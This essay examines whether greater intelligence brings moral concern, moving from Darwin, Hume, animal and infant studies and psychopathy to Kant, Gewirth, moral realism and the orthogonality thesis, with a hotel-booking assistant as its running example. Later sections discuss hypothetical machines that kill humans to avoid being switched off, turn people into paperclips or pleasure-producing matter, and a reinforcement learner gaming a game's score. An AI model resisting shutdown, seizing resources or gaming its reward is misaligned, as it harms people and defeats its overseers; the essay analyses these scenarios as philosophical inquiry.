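Darwin illustrates this with swallows. In late autumn, a mother's urge to migrate can overcome her urge to feed her young, and she flies off and leaves them to die. If her mind were as active as ours, he says, she would be unable to stop picturing the chicks dying of cold once she arrived, and would feel agonising remorse. Her intellect would let her picture the chicks and compare the two urges, but she would suffer only because she already had a maternal instinct.

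The third step is language, which lets members of a group tell one another how they think each should act. Common opinion then becomes the main guide to conduct. Darwin adds that people care what others think of them only because they have sympathy. Finally, habit strengthens both the social instincts and obedience to the group, until a person with a well-trained conscience does the right thing without a struggle.

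On this account, a dog can be kind without being moral. Darwin defined a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them. He saw no reason to think that a Newfoundland dog that pulls a child from the water can do this.

The second step of Darwin's argument is the least secure. It requires antisocial desires to be brief and social ones to last, but some people hold a grudge for decades. By the same mechanism, such a person might forgive an enemy in a moment of sympathy and regret it ever after. Darwin could answer that the community would usually approve of the forgiveness, but then public opinion would explain much of what he attributed to memory. Some communities have also approved of revenge. Darwin himself notes that people once insisted that an insulted gentleman ought to fight a duel.

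### The hive bees

Darwin thought that an intelligent social animal could develop a morality different from ours. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. They would still have a conscience, and a woman who spared her brother would later feel bad for going against a lasting instinct.

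On this view, creatures with the same intellect but different instincts would have different moralities. This conflicts with Kohlberg's hope that more developed thinkers everywhere would move towards the same principles of justice.

The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a "superior bee, we may feel sure, would aspire to a milder solution", meaning that an intelligent bee would look for a gentler way to control the hive's population. Darwin doubted it, replying that people in many societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls, among other practices.

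This answers only part of the objection. Sidgwick's claim was about what the bee would aspire to, and people may do a terrible thing while wishing for an alternative. Darwin also gives reason a larger role elsewhere in the chapter. He says that as small tribes unite into larger communities, each person can see by simple reasoning that they should extend sympathy to fellow citizens they have never met, and eventually to people of all nations. A reasoning bee might extend her sympathy to her brothers in the same way, but only if she already felt sympathy for others.

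Frances Power Cobbe, a religious writer and reformer, objected that Darwin's bee example reversed social duty. Darwin answered that the bees' instincts had developed for the good of the community. But an instinct can benefit a community and still badly harm some of its members, and a creature whose conscience was built on that instinct might not see their suffering as a reason to stop.

### Accounts of sympathy

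Darwin worked in a tradition that goes back to the Scottish philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume says that when we see the signs of a feeling in someone's face or voice, we form an idea of it, and the idea becomes so lively that we begin to have the feeling ourselves. He calls this sympathy, and compares people to strings tuned alike, where the motion of one passes to the rest. We sympathize more easily with people who are close to us or resemble us. But we don't think a good person's character gets worse with distance, so Hume held that we correct for this bias in our moral judgments by taking a more general point of view. Moral judgment therefore requires thought, though in his view thought could never move anyone to act without some feeling or desire.

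Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) gives imagination a larger role. We imagine ourselves in another person's situation, so we can feel things that they do not, as when we blush for someone who doesn't notice they are being rude. To judge our own conduct, we imagine how an impartial spectator would see it. This takes more cognitive complexity than catching a feeling from someone's face, because the spectator has to consider everyone involved.

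Darwin attributed to Smith and the psychologist Alexander Bain a version of the theory in which seeing someone cold or hungry revives memories of our own cold and hunger, and we help in order to relieve our own discomfort. This version makes Smith's account of sympathy sound more selfish than it was. Darwin objected that a stranger's suffering should then affect us as much as a friend's, which it doesn't. He thought the difference made more sense if sympathy had been an instinct directed at one's own community from the start.

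The philosopher Patricia Churchland has given this tradition a biological mechanism. TechTalks' *Will artificial intelligence have a conscience?* (2020) sets out her account, which begins with warm-blooded animals. They can look for food at night and survive in the cold, but they need far more food. In mammals, this favoured a cortex that could learn flexibly. An animal that has to learn most of its skills starts life helpless and depends on others for care. Evolution met that need by adapting the brain's existing reward system. Pleasure and pain had made animals care about their own survival, and now they also made parents care about their young, which Churchland describes as self-love extending into "a related but new sphere: other-love."

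Children then learn their group's norms through imitation, reward and punishment, and by solving social problems. Churchland defines conscience as a person's judgment of right and wrong, which typically reflects a standard of some group the person feels attached to. Attachment explains well why a child cares what her parents think, but it less clearly explains why someone would defy their whole community on behalf of a stranger. Churchland does allow that conscience doesn't always follow the group.

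### Do animals care about one another?

If Darwin was right, some animals should show concern for others without much complex thought. The best known experiment on this is a 2011 study of rats by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues. *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises it. The experimenters locked one rat in a plastic tube and left another free outside. The free rat learned to push the tube's door aside. The rate of opening was 77 percent with a rat inside and 10 percent with the tube empty. Rats that had already learned to open the door kept doing so even when the other rat came out farther away from them, which suggested that they weren't doing it only for company.

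Later experiments weakened this conclusion. Rats that had not practiced opening the door earlier did not keep opening it if the trapped rat came out into a distant chamber. The tube may not be unpleasant, either. Rats burrow, and in one experiment, rats that had spent ten minutes locked in a tube learned to press a lever to get back in. Nugroho and colleagues locked male rats in a tube during four sessions and left it open in the fifth. In that session, the rats spent more time in and near the tube than chance would predict. A rat might like an open tube and still dislike being locked in one, but an experience bad enough to call for rescue should have made the rats more wary of the tube.

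In another laboratory's early trials, the cylinder was so small that the trapped rats struggled and soiled themselves, and the free rats kept away from it. Perhaps the trapped rats' distress did affect the free rats, but made them want to escape it.

Some evidence also supports concern as the motive. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour in ants, describes an experiment in which rats pulled a chain to let a soaked rat out of the water, even though it escaped into a separate chamber where they could not meet it. The same review reports that rats that had freed cage mates from tubes kept opening the tubes just as often when the tubes were empty, which looks more like habit. Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026), in *Animal empathy reconsidered*, conclude that rats have a form of empathy that falls short of the full human kind. They distinguish registering another's feelings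 from registering its situation and its state of mind. A rat might do some of this without thinking of the other rat's trouble as a reason to act.

Darwin's claim that sympathy stops at the edge of the group has held up fairly well. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) found in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* that rats freed strangers of their own strain but not strangers of another strain, unless they had lived with a rat of that strain. Rats fostered from birth by another strain helped strangers of the foster strain. Helping depended on whom the rats had lived with, and kinship alone was not enough.

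Fairness seems to require more than a wish to help. In a 2003 experiment, capuchin monkeys handed tokens to an experimenter in exchange for food. A monkey that got cucumber while its partner got a grape sometimes refused to trade or threw the cucumber back. The monkey may have resented the unequal treatment, or been disappointed with cucumber after seeing a grape. To distinguish these explanations, researchers compare these trials with others in which the better food is visible but no partner gets it.

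Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, combined the original data from 23 studies of inequity aversion, with 60,430 observations of 18 species. They found no evidence that animals object to getting less than a partner, even when they looked only at chimpanzees, only at capuchins, or only at species that earlier papers had reported as sensitive to inequity. Their analysis covers tasks in which an animal accepts or refuses an offer, so other kinds of experiment might still find such an objection. By contrast, in every culture studied so far, children as young as four will give something up to refuse an unfairly small share. Refusing a small share of one's own still falls short of noticing that someone else's share is too small.

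Together, the animal studies moderately support Darwin's first step, at least for help within a group. They can't test his prediction that a conscience would follow if such an animal became as intelligent as a person.

### Helpers and hinderers

Human babies are another test case, because they belong to a social species but cannot yet weigh many considerations at once. If they already favour those who help others, some kind of evaluation comes before complex thought.

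In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed babies a small character with eyes trying and failing to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up from below, and a third pushed it back down. The experimenters then offered each baby the helper and the hinderer. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the study with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Of their 32 infants, 16 chose the helper, the number expected by chance. A much larger later attempt, ManyBabies4, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports the results for the 567 infants included in the analysis, who were between 5.5 and 10.5 months old. Of those who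 saw the hill scene, 49.34 percent preferred the helper. In a control version, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.85 percent preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

This is strong evidence against a sizeable preference in the hill test. Other tests have found more evidence of a preference. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* pools 181 results from 4,036 infants up to 32 months old, who watched scenes of helping, comforting or fair sharing. It estimates that 64 percent preferred the kinder character, give or take about 3 or 4 points. The effect was smaller in studies with more infants, so 64 percent may be somewhat high, although a check for publication bias found none.

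In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) tested the youngest babies in this research, who were five days old. They played two videos side by side, one of a ball helping another up a slope and one of a ball pushing it down. Fourteen of 18 newborns looked longer at the helping, as did 14 of 18 in a replication. When the ball being pushed was lifeless, only 6 of 18 looked longer at the upward push. The samples are tiny, and looking at something isn't the same as approving of it. Geraci and colleagues accept that early responses like these might be social without being moral. A baby could simply be drawn to characters whose movements align with another's.

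Eleven-month-old infants seem to struggle with slightly harder cases. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) reports an experiment in which infants watched puppets that either returned a dropped ball or took it away. The infants looked more at a puppet that always helped than at one that always hindered. When the puppets acted out of character once in five times, the preference became doubtful, and it disappeared if the odd act came first. If these early preferences are real, weighing one act against four others apparently requires further cognitive development. That fits Darwin's view that feeling comes first and comparison later, though it would also fit the view that moral awareness depends mainly on cognitive complexity.

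### Knowing the rules without caring

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotion and a lack of empathy and remorse. It often occurs in people of normal intelligence. If recognizing right and wrong depends on feeling, people with psychopathy should have trouble with it.

In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other offenders whether various acts would be all right if an authority allowed them, adapting questions that Elliot Turiel's group had asked children. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, the psychopaths tended to say that none of the acts, not even breaches of convention, would be acceptable with permission. One explanation is that they lacked empathy and so could not see that a victim's suffering makes some acts wrong regardless of the rules.

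Oddly, though, they erred towards condemnation. One might expect someone who saw no special wrong in hurting people to treat hitting as just another breach of the rules, which a teacher could allow. Blair suspected that inmates who hoped for release were eager to show they had reformed.

In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed that temptation by telling 109 prisoners in advance that half the acts on a list were wrong only by convention, then asking them to pick out which. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict their accuracy, but some components of psychopathy did, as did IQ. This study deserves more weight than Blair's because it had a larger sample and a better design. It suggests that most people with psychopathy can tell moral rules from conventional ones when asked.

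People with psychopathic traits may differ from others more in what they would do than in what they judge acceptable. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students about dilemmas in which harming one person would help others. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do the harm, but no more likely to call it acceptable. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a less clear result from an online study of American workers, in which psychopathy seemed to affect both people's personal standards and their sense of what society accepts.

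One finding does suggest that people high in psychopathy fail to recognise some wrongs. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, people with high and low psychopathy scores gave similar judgments about physically hurting someone to achieve a goal. But the high scorers were more lenient about frightening someone with a threat, which they judged no differently from cases in which nobody was frightened or hurt. People high in psychopathy also tend to be poor at recognising fear in others. They may overlook the wrong in a threat because they don't grasp how bad it is to be afraid, whereas anyone can see an injury.

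A lack of feeling seems to weaken motivation more than it weakens knowledge of the rules, though it also somewhat impairs recognition when another person's emotion is almost the only cue. But everyone in these studies grew up among people who do have such feelings and who repeatedly told them that hurting others is wrong. They could have learned these moral judgments without feeling the sympathy that first gave rise to them.

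### What could stand in for the instincts?

A language model has no ancestors that survived by looking after their young, so Darwin's argument gives no reason to expect that making it more intelligent would give it a conscience. The argument doesn't rule out a conscience either, because something else might serve the same function as the social instincts.

Human text is one candidate, since it comes from creatures that have those instincts and records at great length what they praise, resent and regret. Training on it resembles Darwin's third step, in which the community's opinions become a guide to conduct, but Darwin thought that step works only in an animal that cares what others think. A model can learn from text that people would be angry on behalf of the hotel guest in the wheelchair, but it remains an open question whether the model will give any weight to that anger, or to the guest,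 when it makes the booking itself.

One could reply that predicting what a kind person will write requires an accurate model of how kindness works, and that further training can turn the predictor into an assistant that behaves as a kind person would. Such an assistant could well adjust its conduct to other people's needs much as a sympathetic person does. But the training text also contains cruel, bored and dishonest people, and the model has learned to predict them too. In Darwin's account, the social instincts prevail over hunger and anger when a person looks back because they are always present. Developers would have to make one set of concerns similarly constant, whichever character a user asks the model to play.

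Regret also requires memory. A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless its developers provide for it, so it cannot remember last week's booking and resolve to do better. Its developers can review the booking and retrain the model, but then they are doing much of what a conscience would do.

The alternative is to design the drives directly, an idea Churchland was open to when she spoke to TechTalks. She said that animals need feelings of reward to learn about their environment, but that artificial networks might not: "We just don't know." She added that a machine might need something like emotions, and that engineers might be able to build them in. Darwin's argument doesn't settle whether the machine would have to feel them, which is a question about consciousness. A system might compare its past actions with a standing concern for others, and change its behaviour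 accordingly, without the painful remorse Darwin imagined in the swallow.

The example of the hive bees shows a risk in this approach. Suppose developers gave the hotel assistant a lasting drive to please its clients, a good memory and an excellent intellect. It would review its bookings, find the ones where a client had lost a room, and work out how to prevent that from happening again. It would have something like a conscience, but taking the accessible room would not trouble it. More intelligence would mostly make it better at getting rooms. Rats came to help rats of an unfamiliar strain after living with one of its members, but a booking assistant may never deal with the people its bookings displace. Its developers would have to make sure that it was concerned for those people anyway, even if it only ever saw a note about them from the front desk.

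## Whether reasoning alone could bring an agent to moral concern

Darwin thought that reason could extend an existing sympathy to strangers. Some philosophers have gone further and argued that any agent that thought hard enough about what to do would come to take other people's interests into account, even if it started with no sympathy. If they are right, a machine could reach moral concern without social instincts, and without anyone training it to be considerate. Their opponents, many of whom follow David Hume, think that an agent can use reasoning only to work out how to get what it already wants.

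### Wrongdoing as a mistake

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that no one does wrong knowingly. He says that people who seem to know better but give in to pleasure have misjudged how much good each choice would bring. A nearby pleasure looks bigger than a greater good further off, much as a nearby object looks bigger than a distant one, and anyone skilled at measuring goods would choose correctly. On this view virtue is a form of knowledge, so a better reasoner should behave better.

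The argument works best for people who harm themselves. Someone who drinks too much tonight may well have miscounted, since both the pleasure and the headache are theirs. But when a booking assistant takes the last accessible hotel room for a client who doesn't need it, the client benefits and a stranger who needs the room goes without. Measuring correctly would stop the assistant only if it already counted the stranger's loss. Socrates argued elsewhere that injustice damages the wrongdoer's own soul, which would give every wrongdoer a loss to count, but it is hard to see how that applies to booking software.

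Immanuel Kant grounded morality in rational agency. A rational agent acts on principles, and Kant thought it could work out by reason alone which ones were permissible. On his view, a principle is permissible if the agent can act on it and at the same time will that everyone follow it. His best-known example is a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't mean to keep. If everyone did so, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't borrow money this way. The booking assistant could run the same test. Suppose it puts rooms on hold at six hotels and promises each a decision by noon, without intending to give one. If every assistant did this, hotels would stop offering holds.

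The assistant might understand all this and still break its word, reasoning that holds will keep working because most assistants honor theirs. Kant would answer that the assistant is making an exception for itself that it could not justify to other reasoners. His opponents ask why an agent must care whether it can justify its actions to others.

Kant also gives less support than one might expect to the idea that more intelligent machines will be morally better. He thought people with no training in philosophy could tell well enough what duty required, so the capacity he had in mind does not grow with skill at solving problems.

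### From needs to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show that an agent who rejects morality contradicts itself. His argument, from *Reason and Morality* (1978), begins with the fact that agents act for purposes they think worth achieving. The purposes need not be moral, and a burglar's will do. To achieve almost anything, an agent needs freedom, meaning control over its own behaviour, and well-being, meaning life, health and the other general conditions of successful action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out what Gewirth thought every agent must then accept, from its own point of view:

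1. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
2. I must have freedom and well-being.
3. Other people should not interfere with my having them.
4. I have rights to freedom and well-being.
5. All agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

Claim 4 is still prudential, since it protects only the agent's own interests, but claim 5 is moral. Gewirth moved from one to the other by arguing that I base my claim to these rights solely on being an agent with purposes, and every other agent can make the same claim on the same basis. He concluded that all agents should respect the freedom and well-being of those their actions affect, as well as their own. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. It includes a duty to help people who can't secure these goods themselves, when the helper wouldn't have to make a comparable sacrifice. An assistant that followed it would presumably leave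 the accessible room alone, since its client can sleep ten minutes away.

Critics mostly attack the steps from claim 3 to claim 5. On a modest reading, the "should" in claim 3 means only that interference would be bad for me. A chess player can say in this sense that her opponent shouldn't take her queen. She can accept that he could say the same about his queen and still take it. Similarly, an agent can accept that every agent has reason to want its own freedom protected without gaining any reason to protect anyone else's. If the "rights" in claim 4 mean only this, claim 5 is not a moral claim. If they also give other people a reason to respect them, claim 4 doesn't follow, because needing something is different from having a right to it.

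Gewirth held that an agent who claimed no rights would have to accept that others may leave it without freedom and well-being, and that no agent can accept this. But people can fight hard against something without thinking that it wrongs them. For example, someone caught in a storm will do everything they can to avoid drowning without claiming any rights against the weather.

By Gewirth's definition in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, anyone who makes a moral claim is concerned for other people's interests and not only their own. He says the agent gets there by universalising, because it must admit that other agents have whatever rights it claims for itself. Consistency may well require the agent to admit this, but it is less clear how consistency could make the agent care about other people's interests.

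Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded Gewirth's argument in a proof assistant, a program that verifies each inference. They found and fixed some minor issues, after which the conclusion followed from the premises. They did not set out to defend Gewirth, and critics can accept the proof as valid and still reject a premise that links what I need to what others owe me.

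Even so, some AI researchers have built on the argument. *Safety without alignment* (2023) contends that if Gewirth was right, his principle binds every human and every artificial general intelligence (a system with abilities as broad as a person's). These researchers hope that a machine able to follow the proof would commit itself to respecting people. The machine would first have to recognise itself and humans as agents acting on purposes they had chosen. The booking assistant gets its purposes from its client, so Gewirth's argument may not apply to it. And if an agent did contradict itself by rejecting the principle, it would only be wrong, which would matter to it only if it cared about being wrong.

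### Moral facts and the widening circle

Moral realists believe that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that an AI would come to hold the same moral values as humans. On this view, a machine that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the true values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

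The comparison with mathematics makes it plausible that an agent could discover moral truths by reasoning, but gives less support to the idea that it would act on them. Someone can learn that there are infinitely many prime numbers without being motivated to do anything. Realists who expect a machine to become good therefore need some form of moral internalism, the view that judging an act to be right brings some motivation to do it.

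Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, identifies three claims that would all have to be true for reasoning alone to bring an agent to moral concern. Objective moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and learning them must compel the agent to act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that all three claims are true, but accepts that if they were, they would defeat much of his case that a highly intelligent machine could keep a terrible goal.

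Philosophers are divided on these claims. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 percent of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 percent towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The true share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

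A machine that found and followed the moral truth might also alarm us. Häggström cites an example from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so the machine would have strong moral reasons to turn our matter into something that produces it more efficiently. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested letting the machine have almost all of the accessible universe and keeping the Milky Way for us.

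Peter Singer's argument in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) starts from more modest assumptions. Evolution gave people concern for their relatives and their group. Members of a group also have to justify their conduct to one another, and "because it's good for me" persuades nobody, so they learn to give reasons the others can accept. People used to reasoning this way may notice that outsiders suffer too, and that favouring their own group is as hard to justify as favouring themselves. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it can't know where it will take them.

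This fits the experience of many people who have argued themselves out of a prejudice, but much depends on why the agent cares in the first place. If a booking assistant cared about its client's comfort because comfort matters, consistency could lead it to care about the other guest's comfort too. If it cared because that person is its client, it could reason flawlessly and see nothing arbitrary in ignoring the other guest.

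Singer later defended a stronger view. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argue that an agent can grasp through reason alone that one individual's good matters no more than another's. This makes him a moral realist, and it again raises the question of whether grasping a moral truth would motivate an agent to act on it.

### Hume's two claims

Hume observed in the *Treatise* that writers on morality begin by describing how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how things ought to be. The usual lesson is that purely factual premises can't yield a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. The booking assistant may know that the guest can't use an ordinary room and that the booking will leave her without a usable one. But these facts don't imply anything about what it ought to do without a further premise, such as "don't strand people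 for the sake of convenience".

Gewirth thought he had found a way around this, because he started from what agents value rather than from facts about them. An agent's valuing of its own freedom is more than a bare fact to that agent. But it concerns only that agent's freedom, so his argument depends heavily on the step from there to everyone else's freedom.

Hume's claim that beliefs alone never move anyone to act is independent of the gap between "is" and "ought". An agent might somehow bridge the gap, correctly conclude that it ought to leave the room for the guest, and still not care. Another might do so out of kindness without ever deriving that it ought to.

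### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) applied a similar idea to machines. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. The thesis is named after orthogonal axes, like those of a graph, where a point's position along one axis doesn't fix its position along the other.

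Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers take it to require sensible goals. Derek Parfit, for instance, imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether it is irrational, and says only that the man could be brilliant at getting what he wants.

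Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". He excludes goals too complicated for an agent to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid.

Classical decision theory gives the simplest picture of how goals and intelligence can come apart. An agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

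EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

which adds up the value U of each possible outcome *o*, weighted by the probability P of that outcome if the agent does *a*. Better prediction improves P. The goal is in U.

Suppose the booking assistant estimates a 0.99 probability of getting its client the accessible room if it tries, and a 0.90 probability of getting the client a room at the other hotel. The guest gets the accessible room unless the client takes it. If an outcome is worth 1 when the client has a room and 0 otherwise, the accessible room scores 0.99 and the other hotel 0.90, so the assistant tries for the accessible room. If an outcome is worth 1 more when the guest has a usable room, the scores become 0.99 + 0.01 = 1.00 and 0.90 + 1 = 1.90, so the assistant tries the other hotel. Both versions of the assistant predict equally well that taking the accessible room would leave the guest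 stranded, but only the second counts this when choosing.

Many real minds don't have a separate U that someone could swap out, so Armstrong offers other arguments. One concerns oracles, systems that accurately answer questions about the consequences of actions. Anyone with an oracle could connect it to a simpler agent with any goal. The agent would ask what each option would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal, so the pair would act as one highly intelligent agent with that goal. Someone who denies the thesis would have to claim that nobody could build an oracle, or that it would stop working when a bad agent consulted it. This argument is strong because the agent never has to ask about ethics, though the oracle may know a great deal about it.

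Armstrong also points out that designers with a particular goal would try to stop their machine from drifting away from it. If intelligence always led to the same morality, it would have to do so despite all their efforts. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. The example is less persuasive against Kant or Gewirth, who were talking about agents that can ask what they have reason to do, whereas a chess program evaluates only chess moves.

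*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that decision theory assumes, without argument, that knowledge and values are separate. In living things, perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a fair criticism of decision theory as a description of animals. It shows that an evolved mind must value something, but it doesn't show that it must value other people. Darwin's imaginary hive bees, for example, had values and intelligence, and thought it a duty to kill their brothers.

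The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people move from this to a much stronger claim about what is likely, and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. The criticism is reasonable where it applies, because the thesis would still be true if intelligence and good conduct went together in nearly every machine anyone builds, for instance because developers train their most capable models most carefully. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes only the more cautious claim that a system's intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goal, such as human welfare. Armstrong thinks the main practical lesson is that designers must work to give a machine the goals they value.

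### Knowing what is right and caring about it

The orthogonality thesis concerns goals, so it bears mainly on moral motivation. Dung stresses that it is compatible with a superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than people) that answers moral questions better than any human and writes excellent ethics papers. Such a machine might still use people as raw material for paperclips.

Greater intelligence could therefore improve a system's moral awareness even if the thesis is true. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that language models already show a high degree of moral understanding, and that this makes them less prone to exploit badly worded instructions. Understanding what people care about helps a system do what they mean, but only if it already aims to do so.

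Internalists might object that a machine can't know that killing is wrong and be wholly indifferent, because judging an act wrong always brings some motivation to avoid it. Dung answers by comparing the machine to amoralists, people who discuss morality expertly but aren't motivated by it. Strong internalists, who don't usually dispute that such people exist, deny that they make genuine moral judgments when they use words like "ought". They could say the same about a machine that called killing wrong and then killed everyone, which Dung remarks "is not comforting".

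Strong internalists and externalists would describe the indifferent machine's state of mind differently, although its behaviour would be the same. A strong internalist would say that the machine knows only what people describe as wrong, and lacks moral awareness. Externalists think someone can judge an act wrong without being motivated to avoid it, so they can say that the machine fully recognises what is wrong.

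Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right about motivation. Even if certain moral beliefs motivate anyone who holds them, a highly intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs, perhaps because it lacks a faculty needed to understand them fully. Or it might have other desires strong enough to override them. The first possibility would extend the thesis to moral recognition, but it requires a machine that is superb at understanding everything except these beliefs. Humans understand a good deal of morality, so the gap would need explaining.

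### Why stop at the goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that general intelligence should extend to an agent's own goals. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. But they say the machines that worry Bostrom have general intelligence, which includes stepping back from a task to ask what matters in the wider situation.

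Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In the usual cautionary story, the program realises that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why, if it can think about things so far removed from the game, it can't also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They argue that a general intelligence should be able to reflect on its goals, change them and act on the new ones, as people do.

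Häggström agrees that a machine could reconsider its goal, but asks what standard it would use. If a machine whose goal is to make paperclips is asked to consider protecting ecosystems instead, it will still want paperclips when it compares the two goals. It will therefore judge them by which would lead to more paperclips, and that is nearly always the goal it already has. In a summary of his article, Dung gives the example of a football player who wants his team to win. The player has a reason to keep that desire, because without it he might join the other side.

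Müller and Cannon's list includes the thought that stabbing a human hurts them and should therefore be avoided, other things being equal. The improved AlphaGo would surely accept that stabbing hurts humans, since that is a fact. Hume and Kant disagreed about whether intelligence would also lead an agent to accept that stabbing should be avoided.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips couldn't work out that ecosystems really are more worthwhile than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal of that kind.

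Some agents' current goals would give them reason to change those goals. Bostrom mentions an agent whose final goal is to become compassionate. Häggström describes a paperclip maker threatened by a more powerful machine, which will destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker does so, it gets 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. It calculates that this will yield more paperclips than refusing, so it adopts the new goal. Reasoning has given it a concern for nature, but not because it judged nature to be good.

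Humans are harder to fit into this picture. Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This seems too narrow, since people have starved themselves for a cause. A better explanation may be that people have many goals that conflict and are never quite sure what they are. Bostrom makes a similar observation about why we let our values drift. When someone reflects and gives up a career to look after a parent, she is usually judging one thing she cares about by another. (Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard think that reflection commits a person to more than this.)

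Language models may be more like people than like the paperclip maker in this respect. They learn from the writing of millions of people with different aims, and nobody gives them a single quantity to maximise in everything they do. Reasoning could change a good deal in a system with many half-formed concerns. The system could notice that it protects clients from being stranded but ignores other guests. It could then resolve the inconsistency either by protecting the other guests too or by ceasing to protect clients, depending on which concerns were stronger to begin with.

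Häggström reports a suggestion of Armstrong's that allows for such cases. An agent's goals may change as it reflects and settle into one of a moderate number of final sets, some much better for people than others, depending on the goals it started with. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the agent could instead end up with almost any goals, whereas the Tall Order allows only one final set.

The philosopher Peter Railton proposes a more practical link between intelligence and morality. As Dung recounts it, Railton thinks learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may have a common root. Engineers might then be unable to remove the second ability without damaging the first. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, strictly read, but it would make intelligent and amoral machines unlikely. Railton appeals partly to cognitive deficits in psychopathy,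 for which the evidence is mixed.

Against this, Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise almost any reward its designers specify. Some systems have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles forever instead of playing as their designers intended. This shows that a system can become skilled at pursuing a pointless goal, at least within a single game. Dung leaves open whether an equally wide range of rewards could produce broad competence in the real world. We would learn more about which machines are likely to exist from experiments on that question than from further arguments about which are possible.

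### What people expect of intelligent machines

Many people seem to find it natural that a smarter machine would be morally better. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested this in nine studies with a total of 3,895 participants, preregistering their plans for each study before collecting the data.

In one study, participants read that experts had found a man called Tom, or an AI called OmegaAI, to have extremely high or very low intelligence. Those who read about high intelligence expected the agent to be more moral, whether it was human or AI. In another study, the agent began with very low intelligence and suddenly became much more intelligent, Tom through a pill and OmegaAI through a machine learning breakthrough. Participants then rated the agent as more moral than before, and the increase was larger for the AI.

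Participants might simply have meant that a smarter agent understands moral rules better, which is plausible enough. So in three later studies, Myers and Everett told them to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are. They then asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing moral norms and predicting harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and avoid hurting them. (Competence here means knowledge and skill, so it is closer to moral recognition than to answering well for the right reasons.)

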